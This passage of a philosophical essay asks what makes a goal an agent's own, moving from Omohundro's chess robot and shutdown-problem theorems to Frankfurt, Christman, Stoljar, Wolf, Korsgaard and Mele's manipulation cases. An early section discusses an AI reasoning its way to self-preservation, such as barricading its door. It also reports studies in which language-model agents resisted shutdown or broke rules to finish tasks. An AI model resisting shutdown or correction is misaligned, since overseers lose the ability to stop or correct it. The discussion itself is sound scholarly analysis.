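A robot can make this inference only if it meets three conditions, which are easy to overlook because the robot in the story meets them all. It must have a model of the world beyond the board, including the fact that somebody can switch it off. It must be able to affect that world, and its goal must extend beyond the current game.

An ordinary chess engine has none of these. It searches through positions, which consist of pieces on squares and a few facts such as whose turn it is, so no branch of the search contains an owner or a power switch. Its only actions are legal moves. Its objective function scores only the current game, so winning the next one adds nothing. The neural engine Leela represents some of its later moves in advance, but those are also moves on the board. According to an essay on the website Human Progress, no chess engine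 resists a reboot when it is about to deliver checkmate.

The Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems turned this into an objection in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. The project denies that chess programs literally have goals, but accepts that talking as if they do can be useful. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. With more computing power, the program could search that space further, but it would still never consider stealing a computer, because that isn't a move in chess.

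The post is right that a chess program wouldn't start trying to avoid being unplugged just because it got stronger at chess. But the post also concedes that a system whose search space includes actions outside chess could well find the tactics Omohundro describes. It says that if we taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. The post regards such examples as begging the question, but Omohundro was describing a system that acts in the world, so the concession covers his robot.

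The objection does expose a gap in the phrase "wants to win at chess". A chess program's objective function assigns a number to each board position, but none to being unplugged. Whoever builds the robot has to extend the function to cover the world outside the board, and can do so in more than one way. A robot that wants to win as many games as possible has a reason to stay on, but one that wants to win the highest possible *proportion* of its games has a reason to switch itself off after winning its first game, because further games could only lower that proportion.

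### How many goals lead to survival?

Omohundro recognized that a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, don't lead to self-protection, but he thought they were irrelevant to most real systems. The robot with the perfect record suggests that some fairly ordinary goals don't either. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that covers both kinds of goal. Thornley assumes, among other things, that an agent chooses consistently and doesn't mind the act of tampering with its off switch. Such an agent will try to stop people from pressing the switch if it prefers what it expects to happen when they leave it alone, and will press the switch itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after someone presses it.

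In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we should expect from an agent if we know nothing about its goals. He treats the goals as a random draw from all possible ones, and finds that we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent will make choices that promote its survival. He does find a bias towards choices that leave more options open later. Suppose that being off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent pick from three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a one-in-four chance that it would rather be off. But an agent can also survive in a situation that leaves it very few options, so Gallow doesn't count the bias towards keeping options open as a bias towards survival.

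He also distinguishes what would be useful to *have* from what is rational to *pursue*. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a robot could be better off with the door barricaded and still have no good reason to stop playing chess and move the furniture.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a similar framework but is more sympathetic. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power, including the power that comes from being alive, is useful for most goals. But we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know what it wants, so the idea may not predict much, except about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

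These results matter less for the chess robot than for an unknown machine, because we know what the robot wants. Thorstad's point that an agent may have several final goals, including respect for what people want, does apply to the robot. If it cares enough about its owner's wishes, the owner's request to switch it off changes which action is best, even though staying on would still win more games.

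### Are we imagining an animal?

The Human Progress essay argues that Omohundro's conclusion is popular because of a false analogy with evolved organisms. Until recently, every goal-directed thing we knew was a product of natural selection, and organisms must stay alive to achieve nearly all the goals selection gave them. According to the essay, there is no reason for a machine to have such persistent goals unless people breed machines in unsupervised competition. It recommends that designers give a machine goals that apply only while it is running, and perhaps add a rule that resisting shutdown reduces its reward to zero.

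Omohundro answered this objection by saying that the drives he describes are not restricted to evolved systems. The calculation supports him, since it doesn't involve evolution. And the proposed rule against resistance would be unnecessary if only evolved creatures could have a reason to resist. The essay is more persuasive about the kind of goal the calculation needs. A designer can limit a goal to the present game, and Omohundro's argument doesn't show that machines will have longer-lasting goals regardless of what their designers do. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies another assumption, that an AI will want to re-express its goals as a utility function. Humans are intelligent and have goals, but many turn down chances to improve themselves or gain power.

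Language-model agents, which use a language model to operate a computer, are closer to Omohundro's robot than a chess engine is. In studies from 2025 and 2026, some of these agents resisted shutdown or took other steps to preserve themselves, although this behaviour was uncommon in realistic tasks.

Researchers disagree about what this means. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), connect the resistance to unfinished work. Thorstad puts much of it down to unclear instructions, because clearer ones made it disappear in several models. The Human Progress essay describes it as role-play by systems that have read many stories about scheming humans. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), judged self-preservation only "weakly plausible",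 meaning that the evidence from models available up to mid-2025 was limited, not that self-preservation was unlikely.

Some of these explanations are compatible with Omohundro's. A model that stays on because it thinks finishing the task matters more than an ambiguous request to stop is doing what the chess robot does. That explanation competes with the idea that the model values survival for its own sake, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Role-play is an alternative to Omohundro's explanation, because a model continuing a story need not be working out how to achieve anything. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found that models broke rules most often when they couldn't complete the task otherwise, which fits the instrumental explanation better. But they studied other shortcuts along with self-preservation, and they caution that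 behaviour alone doesn't confirm instrumental convergence.

### Survival as a mark of agency

Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of staying alive, as organisms do, and it got that goal from its goal in chess. The same would happen if its utility function were reversed, because a robot that tries to lose as many games as possible also has to stay on. If many different goals lead to survival once a system has enough foresight and a long enough horizon, then having survival as a goal can't by itself be the reason to count organisms as agents but not chess players.

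An agent doesn't need the goal of survival either. Thorstad describes simple artificial agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins on a grid. The agents could press a button to make a run last longer, but their training rewarded them for having no preference between long and short runs. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, but chose between long and short runs almost at random. Thorstad complains that this makes them less useful, since they often pass up extra coins. But they still select actions in pursuit of a goal, and survival isn't even an instrumental goal for them.

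The obvious reply is that survival is a final goal for an organism but only an instrumental one for the robot. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) similarly argues that an organism's drive to survive is inherent in a metabolism that builds and maintains itself, while a machine's is a "calculation about survival" serving a goal that its training imposed.

*E. coli* is a problem for this reply. The robot represents staying on, represents winning, and connects the two, which is why survival counts as an instrumental goal for it. The bacterium, which just responds to changes in concentration, represents neither survival nor anything that survival would be a means to. If a goal has to be represented, then survival is neither a final nor an instrumental goal for the bacterium. (This is awkward for Omohundro as well, who extended his drives to bacteria.)

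Defenders of the reply can say that a final goal need not be represented, as long as the cell's processes keep the cell going. By that standard the bacterium has survival as a goal, but the robot doesn't, because planning to barricade the door doesn't build or repair its parts. If goals must be represented, the reverse is true. So we can say that both have the goal, the bacterium as an end and the robot as a means, only by applying a different standard to each.

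Some animals do represent dangers to their lives, and the distinction between final and instrumental goals may fit them better. But the laptop programmed to keep its battery charged also has something like survival as a final goal. If that were enough for agency, the laptop would be an agent and the chess robot would not, even though the robot might search through the same actions and protect its battery just as well. Defenders will probably answer that the laptop's goal doesn't count because a programmer imposed it, or because the laptop doesn't maintain itself. Either answer may be right, but neither depends on survival being a final goal.

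## A person who puts chess before having children

Imagine a woman whose father taught her chess when she was six. She turns professional at nineteen, and in her thirties she decides not to have children because a family would leave her too little time for the game. Natural selection shaped her brain, and her love of chess came from her upbringing and years of practice. Her friends may think she will regret the decision, but they would hardly call it less her own because it leaves her without descendants. If owning a choice required the goal of reproducing, a rival who gave up chess to raise four children would own her choice more fully, and there seems to be no reason to believe that.

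We can learn less about survival from this decision, because the player still eats, sleeps and sees a doctor. Someone who ties ownership to self-maintenance could say that her choices are hers because she is a living thing that keeps itself going. So suppose she develops a brain tumour, and the only operation that could save her would leave her unable to play. She understands this and refuses. The choice would still be her own, even though many people would think it a terrible mistake.

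### How selection can produce such a person

Selection favours leaving descendants, but it can still produce someone who doesn't want any. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, explained why in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). They argued that individual organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Selection acted on earlier generations, so it can't adjust an organism's behaviour to its current situation. It left today's organisms with mechanisms that produce behaviour in whatever circumstances they meet.

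Some of the mechanisms probably work by pursuing goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". But Tooby and Cosmides doubted that any computational system could have "maximize your fitness" as a goal. The difficulty is that someone choosing between two jobs, for example, can't observe how many great-grandchildren each would lead to.

Tooby and Cosmides used the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They thought we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it suited the needs and opportunities of people in the Pleistocene, and that it was a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases Susan's fitness. Similarly, we can ask which evolved motives chess appeals to without having to find a hidden reproductive benefit in the player's career, such as prize money for her nieces. Tooby and Cosmides didn't discuss chess, but plausible candidates are the pleasure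 of mastering something difficult and the wish to beat rivals. These motives may have helped her ancestors gain allies and mates, but she can satisfy them by playing chess all her life without having children.

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) also explains why people so often expect organisms to want descendants. Selection involves feedback, because variants that do well become more common. Some psychological mechanisms also use feedback, to bring about a state of the world that they represent. Because of this resemblance, people can mistake the two for one process and conclude that evolution's "goal" must be the organism's goal. Anyone who makes this mistake will think the player is failing at her own goal, when leaving descendants isn't her goal.

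### Acting against one's genes

Daniel Dennett accepted that our interests can diverge from those of our genes, and the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich wrote a book about it, *The Robot's Rebellion*. Stanovich agrees that people began as vehicles for genes, but argues that they can rebel. Much of our behaviour comes from fast, automatic processes, which he calls the autonomous set of systems, but slower, analytic thinking can override them. *What drives the human*, a review of the book in Prospect, gives contraception as an example. Sex became pleasurable because the pleasure led to procreation, and people who use contraception get the pleasure without the procreation.

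Contraception is an odd example of rebellion, because the desire for pleasure is itself a product of selection. A couple using contraception are acting on an evolved desire, not overriding it, in circumstances where it no longer leads to children, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect. The player is a better example if she sometimes longs for a child and decides, after thinking it over, not to act on the longing.

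Stanovich criticizes Tooby and Cosmides, among others, for too readily seeing apparent errors of reasoning as useful adaptations. A habit of thought can be good for the genes and bad for the person who has it. The dispute is about whether our mental mechanisms serve us or our genes, and a person who puts chess before having children could exist whoever is right.

However, a goal doesn't become one's own just by conflicting with one's genes. Stanovich warns that people also pick up *memes*, ideas that spread from mind to mind, some of which may do no good to the people who hold them. Perhaps chess is one of these, and the player is helping it spread without benefiting herself. To rule this out, she needs some way of evaluating her goals, wherever they came from. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* connects this part of Stanovich's view to the philosopher Harry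 Frankfurt.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, started from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A *first-order* desire is a desire to do something, such as play chess. A *second-order* desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. A *second-order volition* is a desire that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt thought only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He called the others *wantons*, including small children and all non-human animals that have desires. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

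He illustrated this with three addicts, each of whom has a craving too strong to resist.

- The *unwilling* addict wants his desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins instead, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.
- The *wanton* addict may also have conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which of them should move him.
- The *willing* addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. He couldn't have resisted, but he has made the desire his own.

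We can replace the drug with chess. One woman plays compulsively, hates it, and wishes she could stop and start a family. Another plays just as much and has never considered whether she wants to be like this. The player in our example has considered it and is glad that chess comes first. All three pursue the same goal, but only the last has fully made it her own. Three women who have children could differ in the same ways, so how fully a person owns a goal can vary even when the goal is the same.

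Frankfurt's theory is *content-neutral*, which means that it puts no limits on what an autonomous person may want. He noted that people may form second-order volitions on any basis, or even capriciously.

Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, raises the common objection that indoctrination can produce higher-order desires too. If the player's father brought her up to despise every life without chess, her approval of her own ambition may be as much his work as the ambition is. Frankfurt accepted this. He thought that if somebody deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, that person and the addict could both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick two switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it does little to show that the addict's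 approval is really his.

Another difficulty is explaining why second-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises about whether she wants to have it. According to Scanlon's *Reasons and Passions*, Frankfurt's later work relied on the idea of identifying with a desire *wholeheartedly*.

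### How a desire was formed

Gerald Dworkin tried to meet the worry about indoctrination by adding a condition on how a person comes to endorse her desires. Her endorsement must have *procedural independence*, meaning that it didn't come from influences, such as hypnosis or manipulation, that bypass her own reflection. He still placed no limits on what she could desire, and thought that an autonomous person could be a tyrant or a slave.

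John Christman applied a historical test to the desire itself. His main condition, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman also required that nothing had prevented her from reflecting properly, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

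The player passes if she noticed at twelve that chess was taking over her life and was happy to let it. But suppose she cried before every lesson when she was six, and only came to love the game later. She did resist, yet it seems wrong to say she can never own her love of chess. Christman's later theory handles this case better. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, it uses the idea of *non-alienation*. Roughly, the test is whether she would feel estranged from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. She would pass if she now laughs about the tears, but not if she realized with horror that she had only ever played to stop her father shouting.

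The source of a goal matters under these tests, but they don't treat natural selection differently from upbringing or programming as such. A woman who learns that selection gave her a longing for children may be content with that explanation, or she may feel that the longing isn't her own. The tests would treat her love of chess the same way.

### Norms that undermine autonomy

Other philosophers think content does matter. Their theories, called *substantive*, limit what someone can believe, want or value and still be autonomous, as an essay in The Philosopher explains. For instance, she might have to regard herself as the equal of other people.

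Natalie Stoljar made a well-known case for a view of this kind in 2000. She relied on what she called the "feminist intuition", which Lee quotes in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* as the idea that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". Her main example came from the sociologist Kristin Luker's study of women in California who sought abortions after taking risks with contraception. The women knew how to avoid pregnancy, and many had weighed the risk. But some of their reasons depended on norms such as that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex, or that pregnancy proves a woman's worth. Stoljar argued that these women could pass tests like Frankfurt's and Christman's and still not be autonomous, because they had absorbed norms that were both false and oppressive.

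If Stoljar is right, content matters, but in a way that gives no special status to reproduction. The norm that a woman is worth less without children is one of those she objects to. If the player gave up chess and had children because she had accepted that norm, Stoljar's theory would count this choice as *less* autonomous than her actual choice. (It wouldn't count against a woman who simply wanted children.)

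Defenders of content-neutral theories can reply that a woman may follow a norm without believing it. If people will think badly of her for carrying contraceptives, she has a reason not to carry them, whether or not she agrees with them. Her options are bad, but she still chooses between them. Khader (2020) makes a related point against theories on which oppressive conditions themselves limit self-direction. Oppressed people often internalize the norms that oppress them, but they also negotiate and resist, and a theory of autonomy should acknowledge both.

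This reply doesn't help with a woman who sincerely believes the norm. But the norm's falsity can't be what makes her choice less her own. A man who turns down a job because his horoscope warned him against it has acted on a false belief, but the decision is still his. The oppressive norm seems different because other people pressed it on the woman from childhood and discouraged her from questioning it. Christman designed his conditions to detect this kind of fact about how people acquire their values. Stoljar could answer that a woman's upbringing can be so thorough that she would reflect carefully and still find nothing to resist. If so, it isn't obvious that she lacks autonomy rather than just being mistaken about her worth.

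### Sanity and the ability to recognise value

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, also thinks that endorsing one's desires is not enough, but the condition she adds is an ability rather than a set of approved values. She imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a brutal dictator. His father gave him a special education and kept him close, and JoJo grew up to admire and imitate him. He now sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and on reflection he emphatically wants to be this sort of person. He passes Frankfurt's test, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does. She thinks he lacks *sanity*, meaning the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

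Wolf expected most people to share her reaction to JoJo. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) studied how people judge him, and their data did not seem to support her expectation.

Even if Wolf is right, her example concerns responsibility. She grants that JoJo's cruelty expresses his deepest self, so his choices could be his own even if he isn't responsible for them. Her condition also doesn't rule out any particular goal. A dictator who could recognise that torture is wrong but ordered it anyway would be sane in her sense.

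The player is sane in this sense if she can see what is valuable about having a family, whether or not she chooses one. If her training had left her able to see value only in chess, we might hesitate to call her decision fully her own, because she could never have properly considered the alternative. But we should hesitate equally over a woman whose upbringing had left her able to see value only in motherhood.

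### Korsgaard on animal action

Christine Korsgaard's theory comes closest to connecting ownership with survival. Her *Animal Selves and the Good* follows Aristotle in saying that organisms have a function, which is to maintain themselves and their kind. A knife's function is to cut, and it doesn't sharpen itself, whereas an organism's function is just to keep functioning in the way characteristic of its kind. *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (Chappell, 2010) quotes her example of a giraffe, whose function is to be a giraffe, to go on being one and to produce other giraffes.

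Animals do this partly by representing the world, and they find the things they represent attractive or aversive. Kohler (2021), in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, explains how this makes an animal's movements its own. Instinct connects how the animal sees a thing with a suitable response, so a bird of prey sees a rodent as something to chase. The bird's movement depends on its instincts as well as on the sight of the rodent, and those instincts belong to its form, the organization that allows it to live as a bird of prey. In Korsgaard's view, the bird as a whole therefore moves itself, whereas if the sight alone caused the movement, its perceptions would control it.

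Korsgaard's theory doesn't imply that a person who puts chess before having children goes against her form, or that the decision is less her own. A giraffe's function includes producing other giraffes, but Korsgaard thinks self-consciousness changes what people have to maintain. A giraffe inclined to run usually just runs, whereas a person can notice the inclination and ask whether to act on it. Since instinct no longer settles what the person does, she needs principles of her own to hold her together as a single agent. She also has what Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, a conception of herself that makes her life seem worth living, and being a chess player could be part of it.

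Korsgaard distinguishes what is good for a person from what is good for her genes or her species. Ageing and death may benefit a species by making room for new individuals that can adapt to change, but they are not good for *me*, because "me" refers to a self with projects and commitments. She could say the same about having descendants.

Chappell discusses the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to paint in Tahiti. As Chappell reads Korsgaard, whether this was the right choice depends on whether Gauguin should decide that he is really the husband who made a promise or the painter who thinks the promise was a misunderstanding. The chess player's case is easier because she isn't abandoning anybody. Korsgaard contrasts people who act on principle with Jeremy, a student who always gets distracted halfway through what he is doing. Jeremy's choices are less his own than the chess player's,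 and having children wouldn't change that.

Korsgaard does think content matters in one respect, because she argues that only moral principles can fully unify a person and that acting badly therefore makes someone less of an agent. Chappell finds it unclear how this would work in cases like Gauguin's, where being true to oneself seems to conflict with doing the right thing. Korsgaard's argument would still give a special role only to morality, not to survival or reproduction.

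To include the player, the theory has to use "self-maintenance" in a different sense for her than for a giraffe. The giraffe maintains a living body and a species. The player maintains a self, and when she refuses the operation, she protects her identity as a chess player and lets her body die. If the refusal is her own, then a human choice is one's own because the person who makes it is unified, and a person can be unified around many different goals.

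### What the chess program lacks

A conventional chess program fails all of these tests, but not because its goal is chess.

| Theory | What the program lacks | Would the goal of survival supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | A preference about which desires should move it | No |
| Dworkin and Christman | The ability to reflect on its goal and where it came from | No |
| Stoljar | The capacity to have values and assess its own worth | No |
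| Wolf | The ability to recognise reasons of other kinds | No |
| Korsgaard | A form that maintains itself, and a point of view from which things are good or bad | Not by itself |

For Frankfurt, the program is at best a wanton that is very good at reasoning. This doesn't make its moves somebody else's, since he says that even an unwilling addict's craving is literally the addict's own desire. But the program can't make winning *more* its own by endorsing it. If we gave it the goal of keeping its battery charged, it would be a wanton about that goal too.

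A programmer might try to fix this by adding a second scoring rule that gives a high score to being moved by the first. It's hard to believe this would make the program's moves its own, because a programmer could just as easily reverse the second rule. But it's hard to say what is missing, which makes the worry about the authority of second-order desires more pressing for people too. Frankfurt would probably say that the program has not committed itself to anything. He didn't think commitment required being human, and he allowed that members of other species, including novel ones, could be persons.

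Oddly, the program technically satisfies Christman's main condition, because it never resisted the development of its goal. A thermostat satisfies the condition for the same reason. But the program fails Christman's requirement that nothing prevent reflection, because it can't reflect on its goal at all.

Wolf's condition shows most clearly why giving the program a goal of survival wouldn't help. If someone collapsed at the next board, the player could see a reason to stop playing, even if she were winning. The program's scoring rule covers only positions on the board, so the program can't take that reason into account. The same would be true of a program that scored only its battery level.

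Korsgaard's theory is the only one of these that gives any reason to think the new goal would make the program more like an agent. But the goal would only give the program a number to maximize, and the program would no more maintain itself, in her sense, than a knife does. It would also have no point of view from which an empty battery was bad. Korsgaard does allow, in *Fellow Creatures*, that a conscious machine would count as an animal by her definition if its pleasant and unpleasant experiences guided it to pursue its own functional good. Such a machine might have no objective function that includes survival, and it could learn to play chess.

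## A person designed to perform one particular act

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a man who has the abilities a conventional chess program lacks, but who exists because somebody wanted him to do one particular thing. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, knows its laws and its present state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, and works out that if she assembles a zygote (a fertilized egg) from particular atoms inside a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She assembles it and finishes her work before he is born.

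Thirty years later, Ernie thinks over what to do, judges that a certain act is best, and performs it. He is mentally healthy, reasons well and has good self-control. Nobody has coerced him, and his motives for the act don't include any value he couldn't give up.

Ernie is clearly an agent, since he selects an action to pursue his goals. Mele asked whether he acts freely and is morally responsible. We can also ask whether the choice is Ernie's own or merely carries out Diana's purpose. Unlike the owner of the capsule robot, Diana planned this particular act and knew it would happen. If a designer's intention ever stops a choice from being the agent's own, it should do so here.

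### The zygote argument

Mele used the story in a two-premise argument about determinism. Cova sets out this argument in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start* before testing people's reactions to it.

1. Because of the way his zygote came to exist in a deterministic universe, Ernie isn't free and isn't morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way an ordinary human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
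3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

The first premise relies on the intuition that Ernie can't be to blame for carrying out a plan that was bound to succeed. The second relies on the fact that determinism, if true, applies to everyone. Your future would have been no more open at your conception than Ernie's was at his, and Diana's knowledge and wishes make no difference to that.

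Kristin Mickelson objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if nobody in a deterministic universe is free, determinism might not be the reason, because people might lack freedom in every other universe too. According to *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), Mele responded to her comments by adopting a weaker conclusion that doesn't explain why people lack freedom.

Mele calls Ernie's act "A" and the event "E", and almost any act and event could take their place. Ernie might sacrifice his queen in a chess tournament, or he might save his own life by jumping out of the path of a lorry. Diana's planning and the comparison with an ordinary zygote would be the same in both cases, so if her plan makes the queen sacrifice less Ernie's own, it also makes the jump less his own.

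Derk Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion with four stories about Professor Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning strongly egoistic.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum in advance, so that he will reason this way later.
3. An egoistic society brings Plum up to reason this way.
4. Plum comes to reason this way in an ordinary deterministic world, without any manipulators.

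Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first story and that no difference between one story and the next is big enough to make him responsible. The source of Plum's egoism changes from story to story, but his motive and crime stay the same.

De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that Michael McKenna runs the argument backwards. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth story, so she should start undecided. If the differences between the stories don't matter, she should stay undecided back to the first. This seems a fair response, because Pereboom's comparisons show that the four cases deserve the same verdict, but not what that verdict should be.

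### Accepting that Ernie acts freely

One way to reject the zygote argument is to say that Ernie is free and responsible. Harry Frankfurt would say this, because on his theory it doesn't matter where a person's motives came from. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) quotes Frankfurt's distinction between two kinds of manipulator. One keeps interfering with the subject's mind, which leaves the subject unfree. The other gives the subject a stable character and then stops interfering, and Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that such a subject can act freely. Diana is a manipulator of the second kind, as is a programmer who finishes a chess program and lets it play.

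In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer compares Diana with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by having sex. They might conceive him intending that he perform a certain act thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intention would be irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for the act. Similarly, the professional chess player's father might have had a child because he wanted to raise a champion. Her victories would fulfil his plan, but few people would conclude that she hadn't chosen her own moves.

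Unlike Diana, parents can't normally guarantee that such a plan will succeed. But if the universe is deterministic, the father's success or failure was also settled in advance, even though he didn't know the outcome. It is hard to see how his ignorance could make his daughter's choices more her own.

As Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that Plum can be responsible if the neuroscientists do all their work at the beginning of his life, but not in the button case, where they intervene directly as he deliberates. On Fischer's theory, a person is responsible only if his way of reasoning is his own, and in that case Plum's isn't.

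Fischer has also suggested that our unease about manipulated people is about their autonomy, and that someone can be responsible without being autonomous. This may support the claim that Ernie is responsible for the choice, but not the claim that the choice is his own.

### Does another person's intention matter?

Critics of the second premise can say that Ernie differs from ordinary people because another agent intended him to act as he did. This difference would also separate programming from natural selection, which involves no intention.

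We can test this idea by removing the other agent. In another of Mele's stories, psychologists secretly replace the values of Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, with those of a murderer called Chuck while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. Most people would hesitate to blame her. De Marco and Cyr then describe Natalie, who is just as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changes her brain in much the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the psychologists' intentions can't fully explain why Sally isn't, because nobody intended what happened to Natalie.

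Suppose, similarly, that lightning had assembled Ernie's zygote from the same atoms. He would have had the same childhood, the same thoughts and the same reasons for his act. If Diana's intention is the only thing that makes Ernie unfree, then the Ernie made by lightning is free. It would be strange if Ernie couldn't know whether he was free without finding out whether a goddess had intended him to act as he did.

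However, what something is can depend on facts about its history that nobody could discover by examining it. A perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit because the mint didn't print it. Perhaps owning a choice also depends on its history. If owning a choice means that it doesn't merely carry out someone else's purpose, then we have to know whether someone else designed the person to make it.

This is the best reason to think that Diana matters, but it depends on the word "merely". Suppose Ernie poisons his aunt for her money. Diana might want the aunt dead for some other reason and not care about the inheritance. The act then serves two purposes. Ernie's reasoning explains why he does it, just as it would if lightning had made him, and Diana's purpose explains why someone with that reasoning exists. Even if Diana is also to blame for the murder, it doesn't follow that Ernie has no purpose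 of his own.

### A history that leaves room for change

The stories about Sally and Natalie suggest that what matters is how a person acquired her values. Chuck once enjoyed torturing animals but had reservations, which he freely set out to get rid of. Sally has the same values as Chuck but never had a chance to consider them before they became hers. One could therefore require that a person has been able to examine and revise her values. De Marco and Cyr call theories of this kind *bypassing* views, because on these theories the problem is influence that bypasses a person's own capacities.

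This explains what is wrong with Sally's case but doesn't help show that Ernie is unfree. He has had thirty years to examine his values, and nobody bypassed his capacities once he had them. Diana foresaw every change of mind he would have, but foreseeing a change doesn't prevent it. De Marco and Cyr point out that, on such views, Ernie is no different from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. Anyone who uses a history requirement to excuse Sally will probably have to accept that Ernie acts freely.

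An incompatibilist might also require a history in which the person could have revised her values differently given the same past and laws. Ernie would fail this test, but so would everyone else in his universe. It is also unclear whether adding chance would make a manipulated person responsible. De Marco and Cyr adapt a story of Mele's in which someone treats a woman called Paru as the psychologists treated Sally. Paru dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker, and it is undetermined until the last moment whether she will kill one, kill the other or fall unconscious. She kills Peter, and if she still isn't responsible, the reason isn't determinism.

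A history requirement also doesn't automatically favour organisms over machines. *E. coli* had no more chance to revise its attraction to aspartate than a conventional chess program had to revise the value it assigns to winning. New parents and religious converts sometimes report that their values changed radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, yet we usually still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. McKenna uses such cases to make it more plausible that manipulated agents can be responsible too.

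### Diana, programmers and natural selection

Diana wants an outcome, foresees the choice that will produce it, and picks her design for that reason. Most designers in the earlier cases do only some of these things.

| Source of the design | Wants an outcome? | Foresees the particular choice? | Picks the design to get that choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana making Ernie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programmer storing a fixed reply to an opening move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
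| Programmer writing a search for good moves | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Owner building the capsule robot | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Natural selection | No | No | No |

A chess program that searches is therefore less like Ernie than it first appears. Its programmer wants it to win but usually can't say what it will play in a position nobody has seen before. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could even beat him. If we object to Diana because she planned a specific act, that objection doesn't apply to most of the program's moves.

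In another respect the programmer did more than Diana. The programmer wrote the program's final goal, whereas Diana only needed Ernie to perform one act, for whatever reasons would lead him to do it. So someone might say that the program's moves are its own but its goal isn't. That position is coherent, but it doesn't depend on what the goal is, so it applies equally to the laptop programmed to keep its battery charged.

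Storing a fixed reply is closer to what Diana does, but we could then doubt that the program chooses its move either because the designer intended the move or because the program just looks it up. To isolate the effect of the designer's intention, we need a program that does search. Suppose a programmer has bet that her program will sacrifice a knight on move 23. The opponent is another deterministic program, so she can play the whole game in advance. She tries thousands of slightly different scoring rules until one leads to the sacrifice, and enters that version in the match. A second programmer happens to write exactly the same code without any bet in mind.

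Both programs search the same positions, compare the same scores and sacrifice the knight, so either both are agents or neither is. The bet explains why the first programmer entered this version rather than another, but the scores explain why the program chooses the sacrifice. She selects among versions rather like natural selection does, except that she knows which move she wants. That knowledge gives us a reason to hold her responsible for the sacrifice, but it doesn't change how the program arrives at it.

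### How people judge manipulated agents

Several experiments have measured how people react to stories like these. The results are evidence about when people attribute freedom and responsibility, which may differ from when anyone has them. But they are relevant to arguments that start from an intuition, such as the zygote argument.

Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who decides after careful thought to kill a Mrs. White, does so, and wholeheartedly approves of it. In one version, a scientist called Dr. Z took Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly brought him up to want her dead. In the other, Dr. Z planned to do this but another family adopted Bill, and he came to hate Mrs. White by chance. In the first version, 36% agreed that Bill acted of his own free will, compared with 91% in the second.

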